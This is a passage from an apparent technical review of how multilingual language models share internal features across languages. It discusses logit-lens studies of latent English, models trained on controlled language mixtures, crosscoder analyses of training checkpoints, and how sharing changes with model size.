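*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study of English and Chinese, introduced the idea that models reuse the same components for what languages have in common and add others for what differs. It began with a task that is nearly identical in the two languages, in which the model should complete "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name.

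In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, Zhang and colleagues found that mostly the same heads performed these functions in English and Chinese. How often each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the two languages but only 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English, so these heads' activity depended more on the task than on the language.

The researchers also found nearly the same steps in two models that had each learned a single language, GPT-2 for English and a version of CPM for Chinese. A similar algorithm is therefore not enough to show that languages share anything inside a model, since two separate circuits could produce it. The test is whether the same heads carry it out for each language. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* reports that monolingual models performed agreement in different layers depending on the language,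 whereas multilingual models used similar layers for all languages.

For the second task, Zhang and colleagues chose the past tense, which changes the verb in English but not in Chinese. They gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with a strong focus on both languages, prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also". The English answer is "walked", while in Chinese the model only has to repeat the verb.

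A group of heads in layer 21 copied the verb in both English and Chinese, and disabling them harmed performance in both. Two heads in layer 19 promoted past-tense words, and at least one of them was often active in English but rarely in Chinese. The languages differed most clearly in the last few MLP layers. When Zhang and colleagues disabled these, the model's accuracy in choosing the past form over the present in English fell from 97% to 47%, about the level of guessing. In Chinese, the proportion of prompts on which the correct verb was the top prediction only fell from 25% to 24%. This shows that the model doesn't need these layers for the Chinese prompts it gets right, but it is little evidence about the other three-quarters.

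This finding also suggests that the similarity scores for the 29 languages may overstate how much of the agreement mechanism is shared, because Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads. In Qwen, the parts that mattered most for English alone were MLP layers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà saw a smaller difference of the same kind in Gemma 2B, where one late MLP layer contributed more to Spanish agreement than to English and contained neurons specific to languages other than English. Languages may share the heads that fetch the subject but differ more in the MLP layers that turn it into a verb ending.

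## Training models on controlled mixtures of languages

Many of the models described so far were trained mostly on English text. The features and attention heads shared across languages in these models might therefore be English ones, with the model converting French or Chinese into something like English before doing anything else. Studies of already trained models give this idea some support, but researchers can't remove English from a model's past training, so the most direct test is to train new models without it.

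### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

The main evidence for hidden English comes from a technique called the logit lens. After its last layer, a model multiplies its activations by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The activations have the same length in every layer, so researchers can apply the same step to a middle layer:

$$\mathbf{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(U\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

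Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$ (rescaled as it would be after the last layer), $U$ has one row for each token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict next if it skipped its remaining layers.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up about 90% of the models' training text. One prompt lists French words with their Chinese translations and ends with "fleur", so the right answer is "花". The lens decoded the middle layers as "flower", a word that does not appear in the prompt.

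To measure this, the researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. On translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts, neither the Chinese nor the English version of the answer had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English version then rose sharply, and the Chinese version overtook it only near the last layer. Tests with German, French and Russian gave similar results. On the simplest task, repeating a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese version instead rose alongside that of the English.

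It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates into English and back. But the lens can describe a state only in terms of tokens, and this can make a state look English when it isn't. Suppose activations had just three numbers, one for the concept of a flower, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for everything else. With invented values:

| | Concept | Language | Everything else |
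|---|---|---|---|
| Row of $U$ for "flower" | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Row of $U$ for "花" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| State in a middle layer | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| State in a late layer | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In the middle layer, "flower" scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and "花" scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the lens makes the English word about 4.5 times as likely. The state contains no information about language, and the English word scores higher only because its row lines up better with the concept. In the late layer, "flower" scores 2.9 and "花" scores 6.2, so the Chinese word is more likely. The 20 in the last column doesn't affect either score, however much the later layers depend on it.

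Wendler and colleagues explain their results with a similar sketch, and they also measured how much of a state the lens misses. They compared how closely states in the largest model align with the vocabulary's rows to how closely those rows align with one another. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30% as Chinese became the dominant language. The lens therefore misses much of what the middle layers hold. They conclude that the model's internal language consists of concepts biased towards English. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model thinks in English, and it resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's default towards English output.

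### English nouns in a French sentence

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that English plays a stronger role. They applied the logit lens to whole sentences that four open models wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones. This didn't happen for small grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

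The researchers had each model write 720 sentences and counted a word as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared among the tokens read from the model's layers. The Mandarin figures are the clearest because Mandarin shares no spellings with English, whereas a word like Dutch "water" is ambiguous. Gemma-2-27B routed 71% of its Mandarin words through English, Mixtral-8x22B 69%, Llama-3.1-70B 55% and Aya-23-35B 41%.

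Aya has the lowest figure of the four models and was trained on the most languages, 23, which suggests that a broader training mixture reduces reliance on English. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models may route more through English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya doesn't fit that explanation, since its figure is lower than Llama's even though it has half as many parameters.

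These counts have the same weakness as any reading from the lens, so Schut and colleagues also intervened on the model. They computed a steering vector for a topic, such as the activations for "love" minus those for "hate", and added it to the model's activations while it generated text. Vectors computed from English text generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers reason that if the space were universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

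That inference depends on the vectors being equally good estimates of the concept. A model trained on far more English may represent "love" more cleanly in English sentences, so an English vector could contain less noise while pointing in the same shared direction. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They blended a model's activations for "The capital of Canada is" with its activations for the same prompt in another language. Accuracy stayed at about the level expected from the two languages, and mainly the language of the answer changed. We would expect this if each set of activations were the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language. The models still tended to answer in English.

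### Other ways of reading the same state

The logit lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this assumption often fails, and that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a correction for each layer that best predicts the model's final state. But that correction can turn an English intermediate state into the Chinese answer that follows it, so Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens.

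*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared both lenses with a method that doesn't involve the vocabulary. This method models the activations for each language as a bell-shaped distribution, then estimates which distribution a new activation belongs to. On exam questions in many languages, the plain logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods did. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, the logit lens still showed a strong English signal, while the distribution-based method already favoured the language of the question.

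A state can lie among the states for French text and still decode to an English word, so the methods don't contradict each other, but they do make "the language of a middle layer" a less definite idea. Bayazit and colleagues also found that English competed more strongly with the right answer in Llama 2 than in Aya-23 and Apertus, two models with broader training. Schut and colleagues cite similar work in which models with a lot of Japanese training leaned towards Japanese. The bias seems to depend on the training text, but these finished models also differ in size, tokenizer and many other respects.

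### Nine models with known training text

Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, changing the share of English and dividing the rest equally among the other four:

| Models | Layers | Parameters | Training text | English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-2-style models | 12 | 177.6 million | Web pages | 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% |
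| One GPT-2-style model | 12 | 177.6 million | Non-English text, 25% per language | 0% |
| Four TinyStories models | 4 | 68.5 million | Simple stories translated into all five languages | 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% |

The 12-layer models were each trained on about 3.55 billion tokens. When 90% of those are English, each other language gets only about 89 million. Llama 2's training data included 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, even though Chinese was 0.13% of the total. A 90% English model of this size is therefore trained on far less text in its minority languages than a commercial model with a similar percentage of English.

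The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages. The cross-layer transcoders were also trained on balanced text, whatever mixture the model itself had seen, so a lack of Arabic in their training data can't explain a lack of Arabic features. The transcoders are still incomplete. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes software from the same research group, reports that such transcoders account for about 70% to 80% of the variance in the outputs they are trained to reproduce.

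### Computing the multilingual score

To find out where the languages come together, Harrasse and colleagues computed the multilingual score of every feature, which is the entropy of its activity over the five languages, divided by log 5. Take a feature with 96% of its activity in Arabic and 1% in each of the other languages. Using natural logarithms, its score is

$$H = -\frac{0.96\log 0.96 + 4\,(0.01 \log 0.01)}{\log 5} \approx \frac{0.039 + 0.184}{1.609} \approx 0.14$$

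For a feature equally active in all five, the entropy is $-\log 0.2 = \log 5$, which gives the maximum score of 1.

The score is less sensitive to a moderate bias. A feature with 60% of its activity in English and 10% in each other language still scores about 0.76, so the average can be high even when the space is biased towards English. A high score also does not guarantee shared meaning, because a feature for commas could score close to 1.

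For each layer, the researchers averaged the scores, giving more weight to features that are active more often. They based the main version of the score on the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly, to avoid counting accidental matches that would make the first layers look too multilingual. Many features in those layers respond to a single token, but they may also respond to unrelated tokens in other languages because the dictionary is limited.

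### A shared middle without English

In all four 12-layer models that read English, the score was fairly low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had a curve of the same shape, peaking in layers 5 and 6. This is the clearest evidence that the shared space does not have to be English, since that model had hardly any English to convert other languages into and no dominant language that could have taken its place.

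The attribution graphs are consistent with this. For prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", groups of features in the middle layers were active across languages. Even in the model with 90% English, a group of English features in the late layers was sometimes missing, so the model doesn't always seem to use English as an intermediate step. Predicting function words depended mostly on language-specific features, which agrees with what Schut and colleagues found for "du" and "le".

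The 4-layer models had no such curve, and all their layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size. But the 4-layer models also learned from different text, simple stories that existed in all five languages, so size isn't the only possible cause. The published results for these models also use the general version of the score, which covers all the text and differs from the main version mostly in the earliest layers. Training a 4-layer model on the web pages would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the text.

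English may still affect how much is shared. Harrasse and colleagues report that when English made up 20% of the training text, about 77% of the features specific to other languages overlapped with English-specific ones. This overlap rose to about 84% when English made up 90% of the text. In the 20% mixture, features of the four other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%, but this difference nearly disappeared in the 90% mixture. The researchers interpret this as other languages converging on English.

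The published percentages are probably not based on the stated definition, under which a frequent feature is specific to a language if at least half the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of its sequences were French and half English, so overlaps should be close to zero. The rise may be real, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

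### Is the shared middle an architectural property?

The experiments by Harrasse and colleagues support the claim that the shared middle does not require English or any other dominant language. This is narrower than their description of it as "a fundamental architectural property". They varied the training mixture but kept the same basic design in all nine models. The main architectural change was the number of layers, and the pattern disappeared with fewer layers. If English draws the other languages together, the training text also affects how much they share.

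The researchers also acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models with more than 10 billion parameters, that they used only one type of tokenizer, and that they didn't fully examine how much the results depend on the random starting values. As a check on a larger model, they examined Llama-3.2-1B, whose score also rose in the middle layers. But its score jumped in the last layer, where the other models' scores fell. The researchers attribute the jump to weakly active features that have little effect on the reconstruction but a large effect on the score.

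Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, provide better evidence that the pattern extends to larger models. They trained four models, each with 24 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. To test whether a model needs translated sentence pairs to connect two languages, they varied the share of pairs in the text: 0%, 1%, 2% or 5%.

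The pairs made little difference. In all four models, English and Finnish representations overlapped in the middle layers, and the neurons most specific to one language were in the first and last few layers. In layers 14 and 15, close to 60% of the neurons gave almost no indication of whether the text was English or Finnish. Correlations between the activations on 20,000 sentences and those on their translations peaked at about 0.7, far higher than in an untrained model or when sentences were randomly matched with translations.

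This makes it unlikely that the shared middle is peculiar to very small models or depends on translations in the training text. However, the measures can't single out shared features. The correlation method allows for a linear transformation between languages, so two languages with separate but matching sets of features would also score highly. English also dominated the training text of every model. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on nine languages, with half the text in English and 200 saved checkpoints. Applying the multilingual score to such a model would extend the test to nearly ten times the size, though still not to a model trained without English. Testing a model trained on 90% Chinese text could also show whether the shared space leans towards whichever language dominates.

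### From a shared meaning to a word in one language

If the middle layers are mostly shared by all five languages, the last layers have to produce a word in the right language. In the models of Harrasse and colleagues, this depends largely on a few features in the late layers. Each is active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in its language, regardless of topic. They tend to be inactive only at the beginning of a sequence, where the first few letters could be French, English or German. In the graphs, their activity traces back to the input tokens and to features in the early layers, so information about the language can bypass the shared middle layers.

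Dominant languages had fewer features that signal them than other languages did. The researchers compare this to Claude's tendency to default to English, which would also reduce the need for features that signal English.

To test the late features, the researchers set those of one language to zero and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only after they changed more features or tried a range of intervention strengths. The late features therefore affect the output language, but some of the information must be elsewhere.

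### Why Arabic still does worse

Sharing the middle layers doesn't make a model equally good in every language. Even the model trained on 20% of each language did better in English. One test prompt was the equivalent of *The opposite of "men" is "*. In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features for men and women was missing from the Arabic graph, although it appeared in Arabic when English made up 50% or less of the training data. Harrasse and colleagues think that this group competes with features that copy "men" from the prompt, and that the model copies the word when the group is missing or weak.

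When they strengthened the men-and-women features and suppressed the copying ones, the model answered correctly in Arabic. They chose the strengths by trying multipliers of up to 30 in either direction. This is only moderate evidence for their diagnosis, because adding a strong signal about men and women could easily make "women" more likely whatever caused the original mistake.

Their other approach was to finetune the model on Arabic, Chinese or German and look for the features that had changed, assuming that finetuning changes whatever had limited its performance. The largest changes were in the late layers, where the features that changed most became stronger and came to favour words in the target language. This fits the idea that the original late features were too weak. But finetuning might change the late layers most in any language, including English, where the model already did well.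 Finetuning on English in the same way would test this.

The explanation for Arabic goes back to its tokens. The shared tokenizer breaks Arabic words into more pieces than English ones, and the pieces correspond less well to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words:

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between tokens and morphemes (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
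| Fragments with no meaning of their own | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer splits English "reading" into "read" and "ing", both of which have a meaning. It splits the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", so the first piece joins the article to part of the noun. The model uses layers 0 to 3, a third of its depth, to put such words back together. Arabic still reaches the shared features in layers 5 and 6, but with a weaker signal. Languages whose words were broken up more had weaker connections from their tokens to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82).

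The shared vocabulary doesn't seem to put Arabic at a disadvantage. Harrasse and colleagues compared its tokens per word with those of tokenizers made for single languages and found ratios close to 1 for all five languages, so they attribute the splitting of Arabic words to their structure. Because Arabic words take more tokens, a million tokens of Arabic contain about 22% fewer words than a million tokens of English. Some of that difference is harmless, because Arabic often attaches articles and prepositions to the following word, but a mixture with equal numbers of tokens may still give the model less Arabic to learn from.

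Fragmentation explains the Chinese results less well. After finetuning on Arabic or German, the early layers became better at assembling words, as this account predicts, but after finetuning on Chinese they assembled words less. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on memorising Chinese than on learning general rules for it, but they haven't tested this directly.

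## Why larger models might share more

Harrasse and colleagues varied the training text but hardly varied model size, so their experiments don't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than the 18-layer model does. That result is odd if the point of sharing is to save space. Representing smallness once takes fewer parameters than representing it separately in English, French and Chinese, and small models have the fewest parameters to spare, so they should share the most.

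Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) build on a version of this argument in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They hypothesise that a model first learns each language separately, and that its limited capacity then forces it to find more compact representations that several languages share. They also cite Dufter and Schütze's (2020) observation that surplus parameters may hinder a model's multilingual performance.

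The argument assumes that a small model has to represent every concept in every language, but it could leave some out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training text contains 10,000 concepts in three languages. Representing them separately takes 30,000 features, while sharing them takes 10,000 plus some for the words of each language. A model with room for 12,000 features would benefit from sharing, but it could also use nearly all of them for English and not represent most of the concepts in Chinese. Training rewards accurate prediction rather than efficient use of features, and if Chinese is rare in the text, ignoring it makes the model's predictions only slightly less accurate overall. The few Chinese features that the model does learn might be for the script and the most common characters, which have no counterpart in English. The model would then share a low fraction of its features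 because it has so little room.

So a shortage of parameters could push the shared fraction either up or down. There may also be no general pattern to explain, since the Claude result compares only two models, which differ in much more than size.

### Five explanations and what they predict

| Possible reason for more sharing in larger models | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| They learn more abstract concepts | English sentences and their English rewordings also overlap more in larger models |
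| They have more layers between the input and output stages | At equal size, a deep, narrow model shares more than a shallow, wide one |
| They know the weaker languages better | The gain is largest for weaker languages and disappears between models of equal skill |
| They have trained for longer, and features that began apart have merged | Sharing rises during training in a model of fixed size |
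| Their feature dictionaries differ in quality | The gain changes with the dictionary and disappears in measures that don't use one |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Developers often train larger models on more text, so an effect of longer training would look like an effect of size.

In the models trained from scratch, the shared middle was missing with 4 layers but present with 12, so 18 layers should be enough to have one. Extra layers might still make it longer. If the input and output stages took up eight layers in total, a 12-layer model would have four layers left for the middle and a 48-layer model would have 40. The average overlap over all layers would then rise steeply, but the peak would not have to rise. Depth alone doesn't explain the Claude comparison very well, because the factor of two probably comes from the middle layers, where sharing is highest in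 both models.

### Comparing checkpoints with a crosscoder

Researchers can hold size, depth and tokenizer fixed by studying checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would be of limited use, though, because feature 500 in one autoencoder has no particular connection with feature 500 in another.

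Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore used crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several models at once and describes all of them with one list of features:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,\mathbf{x}_c+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c=W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

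Here $\mathbf{x}_c$ is the activation of checkpoint $c$ on some token, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has a single activity in $\mathbf{f}$ but a separate direction in each checkpoint, given by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}^{c}$. Training keeps the reconstruction errors small across all checkpoints and penalises each active feature in proportion to the length of its directions. If a concept doesn't exist at an early checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero.

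A feature can be present without mattering, so the researchers also estimated its effect on subject-verb agreement. They asked how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would change if they set the feature to zero, using the integrated gradients described earlier. For each feature $i$ they then calculated how its total effect divides between the checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c}=\frac{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{c'}|}$$

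A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints would have 60%, 30% and 10% of its effect at each.

The multilingual part of the study used the 1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. The crosscoder had 16,384 features for the middle layer. These are some of the features that mattered for agreement in English and French, with the share of their effect at each checkpoint:

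| Feature responds to | Languages | 6B | 55B | 341B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses, question marks and exclamation marks | All six examined | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The main verb | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Words for "boss" or "chief" | English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Relative pronouns such as "that" and "que" | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
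| Proper nouns | All six examined | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

At 6 billion tokens, many features belonged to one language, and the shared features specific to that stage were mostly for punctuation. Shared features for more complex constructions came later. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as monolingual features consolidating into multilingual ones. But the shares in the table can't show whether the monolingual features merged or new multilingual ones replaced them. The English main-verb feature, for example, may have merged with its French counterpart, or it may have faded while a new multilingual feature formed.

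The overlap among the ten most influential features for agreement in Arabic, Hindi, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese did not rise steadily. For number agreement, the overlap among the four European languages was moderate at 6 billion training tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion, and was clearly higher at 341 billion. One possible reason for the dip is that the early overlap came from features for punctuation and for word fragments that these languages spell alike. As those features lost importance, the overlap would fall until more abstract features replaced them.

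The model's accuracy on agreement was about the same at 55 and 341 billion tokens, so better performance on the task doesn't explain the late rise in how alike its features were. Differences between dictionaries are also a less likely explanation, because one crosscoder covered all three checkpoints. The crosscoder may even hide part of the change, because it combines evidence from every checkpoint to compute a feature's activity. If the last checkpoint treats English and French alike, the crosscoder may partly impose that grouping on the first.

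Ten features per language is a very small sample, so changing one feature moves the overlap by ten percentage points. The estimates also cover only one layer of one model.

Arabic and Hindi gained much less. Most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation and parentheses. Hindi's own influential features contained more information about the object of the sentence and the aspect of the verb, which fits its grammar, since a Hindi verb can agree with either its subject or its object. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the European languages benefit from both a common script and similar, predictable agreement. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese are also related, and the last three are Romance languages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the script.

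### Abstraction in models that know one language

The same study gives some support to the idea that sharing follows from abstraction. Pythia-1B, a model trained mainly on English, went from chance to more than 90% accuracy on English agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. After 1 billion tokens, it relied on features for particular word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans" or the "-ists" in "elitists". By 4 billion, it had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. By 286 billion, it had one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", though its accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion.

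Pressure to save space across languages can't have made Pythia's features more abstract, because Pythia doesn't need to combine French with English. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people is also much better suited to being shared with French than a feature for "-ans". Features could therefore become abstract first and be shared between languages as a result. But this would explain the Claude result only if larger models develop more abstract features than small ones with the same training, which a comparison of checkpoints can't test.

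*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) provides more evidence that languages can converge without competing for space. It compared models that had each learned a single language and had no parameters in common, so nothing forced them to represent the languages similarly. The comparison used centred kernel alignment, a measure of whether sentences that are close together in one model have translations that are close together in the other. Models trained on more text were more alike by this measure, while the score for shuffled sentences stayed near zero.

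The result is about the arrangement of sentences, not features, since two models could arrange their sentences in the same way using completely different directions. It still makes one step in the longer-training explanation more plausible, because representations that are already arranged similarly should be easier for a single model to merge.

### Neurons that stop belonging to one language

Riemenschneider and Frank followed individual neurons through training, which avoids the question of dictionary quality. They chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and collected Wikipedia sentences with and without each sense. They then used a model to translate the sentences into the other languages. For each language, they scored every MLP neuron in BLOOM-560M by how well its activity predicts which sentences contain a given sense. A neuron that scores highly for "earthquake" in both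 English and Spanish is a candidate for a shared representation.

Early in training, the scores in different languages were largely unrelated. By the end, any given pair of languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons for a concept. Two random lists of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 MLP neurons would share two or three. Most of the top neurons still differed between languages (the intersection over union was only about 0.09). The overlap was concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

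The model's layers also came to differ more in how well a probe could identify a text's language from them. After 1,000 training steps, the probe did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered towards the output.

To see whether the neurons influence what the model writes, the researchers took the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish text and set them to the activity they typically have when the concept is present. They then let the model write freely from an empty prompt:

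- At step 10,000, the neurons for "earthquake" produced text related to earthquakes, mostly in Spanish.
- At step 400,000, they still produced text about earthquakes, but now mostly in English.

The neurons evidently still represented the concept but had lost most of their connection to Spanish. When no language was specified, the model defaulted to English and Chinese, the most common languages in its training data. Neurons found with Swahili text did not produce much Swahili at any checkpoint.

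These results are good evidence that models come to share concepts across languages during training, but weaker evidence for the capacity theory. BLOOM-560M has the same number of parameters at step 1,000 as at step 400,000. It may run out of space as it learns more and then have to compress, but the alignment between languages changed little after step 100,000, and the study doesn't measure how much of its capacity the model uses. Longer exposure to each language would explain the same trend without any shortage of space.

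The capacity theory predicts that sharing falls as models grow, which could be tested by comparing models of different sizes. BLOOM-7B1, for example, has about 12 times as many parameters as BLOOM-560M and should have to compress less. Riemenschneider and Frank report the same trends in the larger model, and also in a 257-million-parameter model that they trained on 16 languages in equal amounts. They use these models to confirm the trends and don't examine whether the amount of sharing falls with size.

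A common script seems to help languages converge at the start of training, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In their own model, the languages first split into those written in Latin letters and those written in Cyrillic. Later, groups of related languages formed within that split, and the African languages in the sample were less aligned with the Germanic and Romance ones, though all use the Latin alphabet. In BLOOM, four related languages of southern India were highly similar despite having four different scripts.

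### Agreement heads in twelve models

Gidi and colleagues tested how model size affects the attention heads responsible for verb agreement. They used a smaller set of 16 languages and 12 models, including five versions of BLOOM from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2. The similarity of the heads across languages rose with size in some model families, but levelled off or barely changed in others. Neither size nor a model's accuracy in a language reliably predicted the similarity.

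This is the most direct evidence so far that sharing doesn't automatically increase with size, and it covers far more models than the Claude comparison. However, agreement may be a poor test of whether size matters. Pythia-1B had nearly mastered English agreement after about 1% of its training, so a larger model has little room to improve. Paragraphs on a wide range of topics involve much rarer concepts, which a small model might represent in English but not in Chinese. If so, larger models would share more features over whole paragraphs while using much the same heads for agreement.

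The researchers kept only verbs that a model conjugated correctly, so the results for small models include only the cases they could handle. If larger models share more because they handle the weaker languages better, this filter removes much of the difference in skill that would lead to more sharing. The lack of a clear trend is therefore compatible with that explanation, but harder to reconcile with the idea that larger models share more of everything.

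Heads and features are also different units of measurement. A larger model has more heads, and the same task could be split among them slightly differently for each language. That would lower the correlation between two languages' grids of head scores even if the heads read the same information about the subject.

### More sharing at the same size

Models of similar size can differ considerably in how much they share. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. They counted a neuron as active in a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output for text in that language. A shared neuron is active in all six. They then compared the number of shared neurons with the average number of other active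 neurons per language:

$$\text{shared neuron ratio}=\frac{|N_{\text{shared}}|}{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{l}|N_l\setminus N_{\text{shared}}|}$$

Here $N_l$ is the set of neurons active in language $l$. With 300 shared neurons and an average of 200 others, the ratio would be 1.5.

Within groups of similar size, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the ratio rose from one generation to the next, along with the models' scores on multilingual tests. The correlation between the two averaged 0.92, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each group can contain at most four of the 20 models. Still, size changed little within these groups, so training alone must be able to increase sharing.

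The ratio is also very sensitive to the weakest language. Chen and colleagues call all neurons outside the shared set "exclusive", so a neuron that is active in every language except Swahili counts as exclusive in five of the six languages. If the next version of the model is better at Swahili and uses that neuron for it, the neuron becomes shared, even though nothing has changed in the other five. Much of the increase between generations might come from improvements of this kind, as the explanation based on weaker languages predicts.

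A second measure compares the importance of the two groups by dividing the damage per neuron from removing the shared neurons by the same figure for the others. The two groups mattered about equally in the older Qwen1.5 models, but in Qwen2.5 removing shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage per neuron.

On this measure, Chen and colleagues classify Llama-3.2-1B as low, Llama-3.2-3B as medium and Llama-3.1-8B as high, which matches the direction of the Claude result. Model generation doesn't explain this order, since the 8-billion-parameter model is the oldest. But three models from two releases are too few to establish that size is the cause, especially as the larger ones also did better on the multilingual tests. On a set of school mathematics problems in Swahili, the three models scored 22.8%, 30.8% and 38.8%, in order of size.

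### Larger models that keep languages further apart

The best evidence that larger models share less comes from Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*. They studied Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion, and concluded that larger models are more likely to leave the shared space. Their explanation is the reverse of the capacity argument, that a model with many more parameters has room to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language.

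The models answered multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. At every fourth layer, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer choices in the question's language and of their English translations. In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen, the English translations were more probable in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the answer choices in the question's language became more probable than the English ones at layer 22 and remained so.

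As with Llama 2, the lens measures how closely a state resembles English words, not how much the languages share. A larger model might have a middle space that is less English but shared just as much across languages. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compared three ways of reading a middle layer, and the plain logit lens also gave English much more weight there than the other two did.

In a second test, which didn't use the vocabulary, Lim and colleagues plotted the models' activations for 50 questions in many languages, along the few directions in which the activations varied most. In Gemma 2 9B, the languages mostly overlapped from layer 18 to layer 38. In the 27B model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters. The two Qwen models tested, with 3 and 32 billion parameters, differed similarly.

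The clusters do show that language accounts for more of the variation in the larger models. They don't show that fewer features are shared. Suppose the activation for a question is the sum of a part for its meaning, $\mathbf{m}$, and a part for its language, $\mathbf{l}$. For the same question in French and Chinese, the difference is

$$(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{l}_{\text{French}})-(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{l}_{\text{Chinese}})=\mathbf{l}_{\text{French}}-\mathbf{l}_{\text{Chinese}}$$

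If the language part is ten times as strong in a larger model, the clusters are ten times as far apart, but both languages still share every feature in $\mathbf{m}$. Intersection over union would hardly change, because it counts features regardless of how active they are. The results for Gemma and Claude could therefore both be right.

That explanation must be incomplete, because the separation affected the models' answers. In several of the models, languages whose middle layers leaned less towards English tended to have lower accuracy and to agree less with other languages. Adding a vector that pushed the activations towards English improved the smaller models' answers but helped the larger models less. This fits the idea that the larger models keep some useful knowledge in language-specific form, though they may also have less room for improvement, as Lim and colleagues point out.

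### One family, one mixture, several sizes

Karne's study of three sizes of Gemma-3 comes closest to a proper test. Its dictionaries have the same width in all three models and similar sparsity, with about 10 to 20 features active at a time, but Karne doesn't estimate how overlap changes with size.

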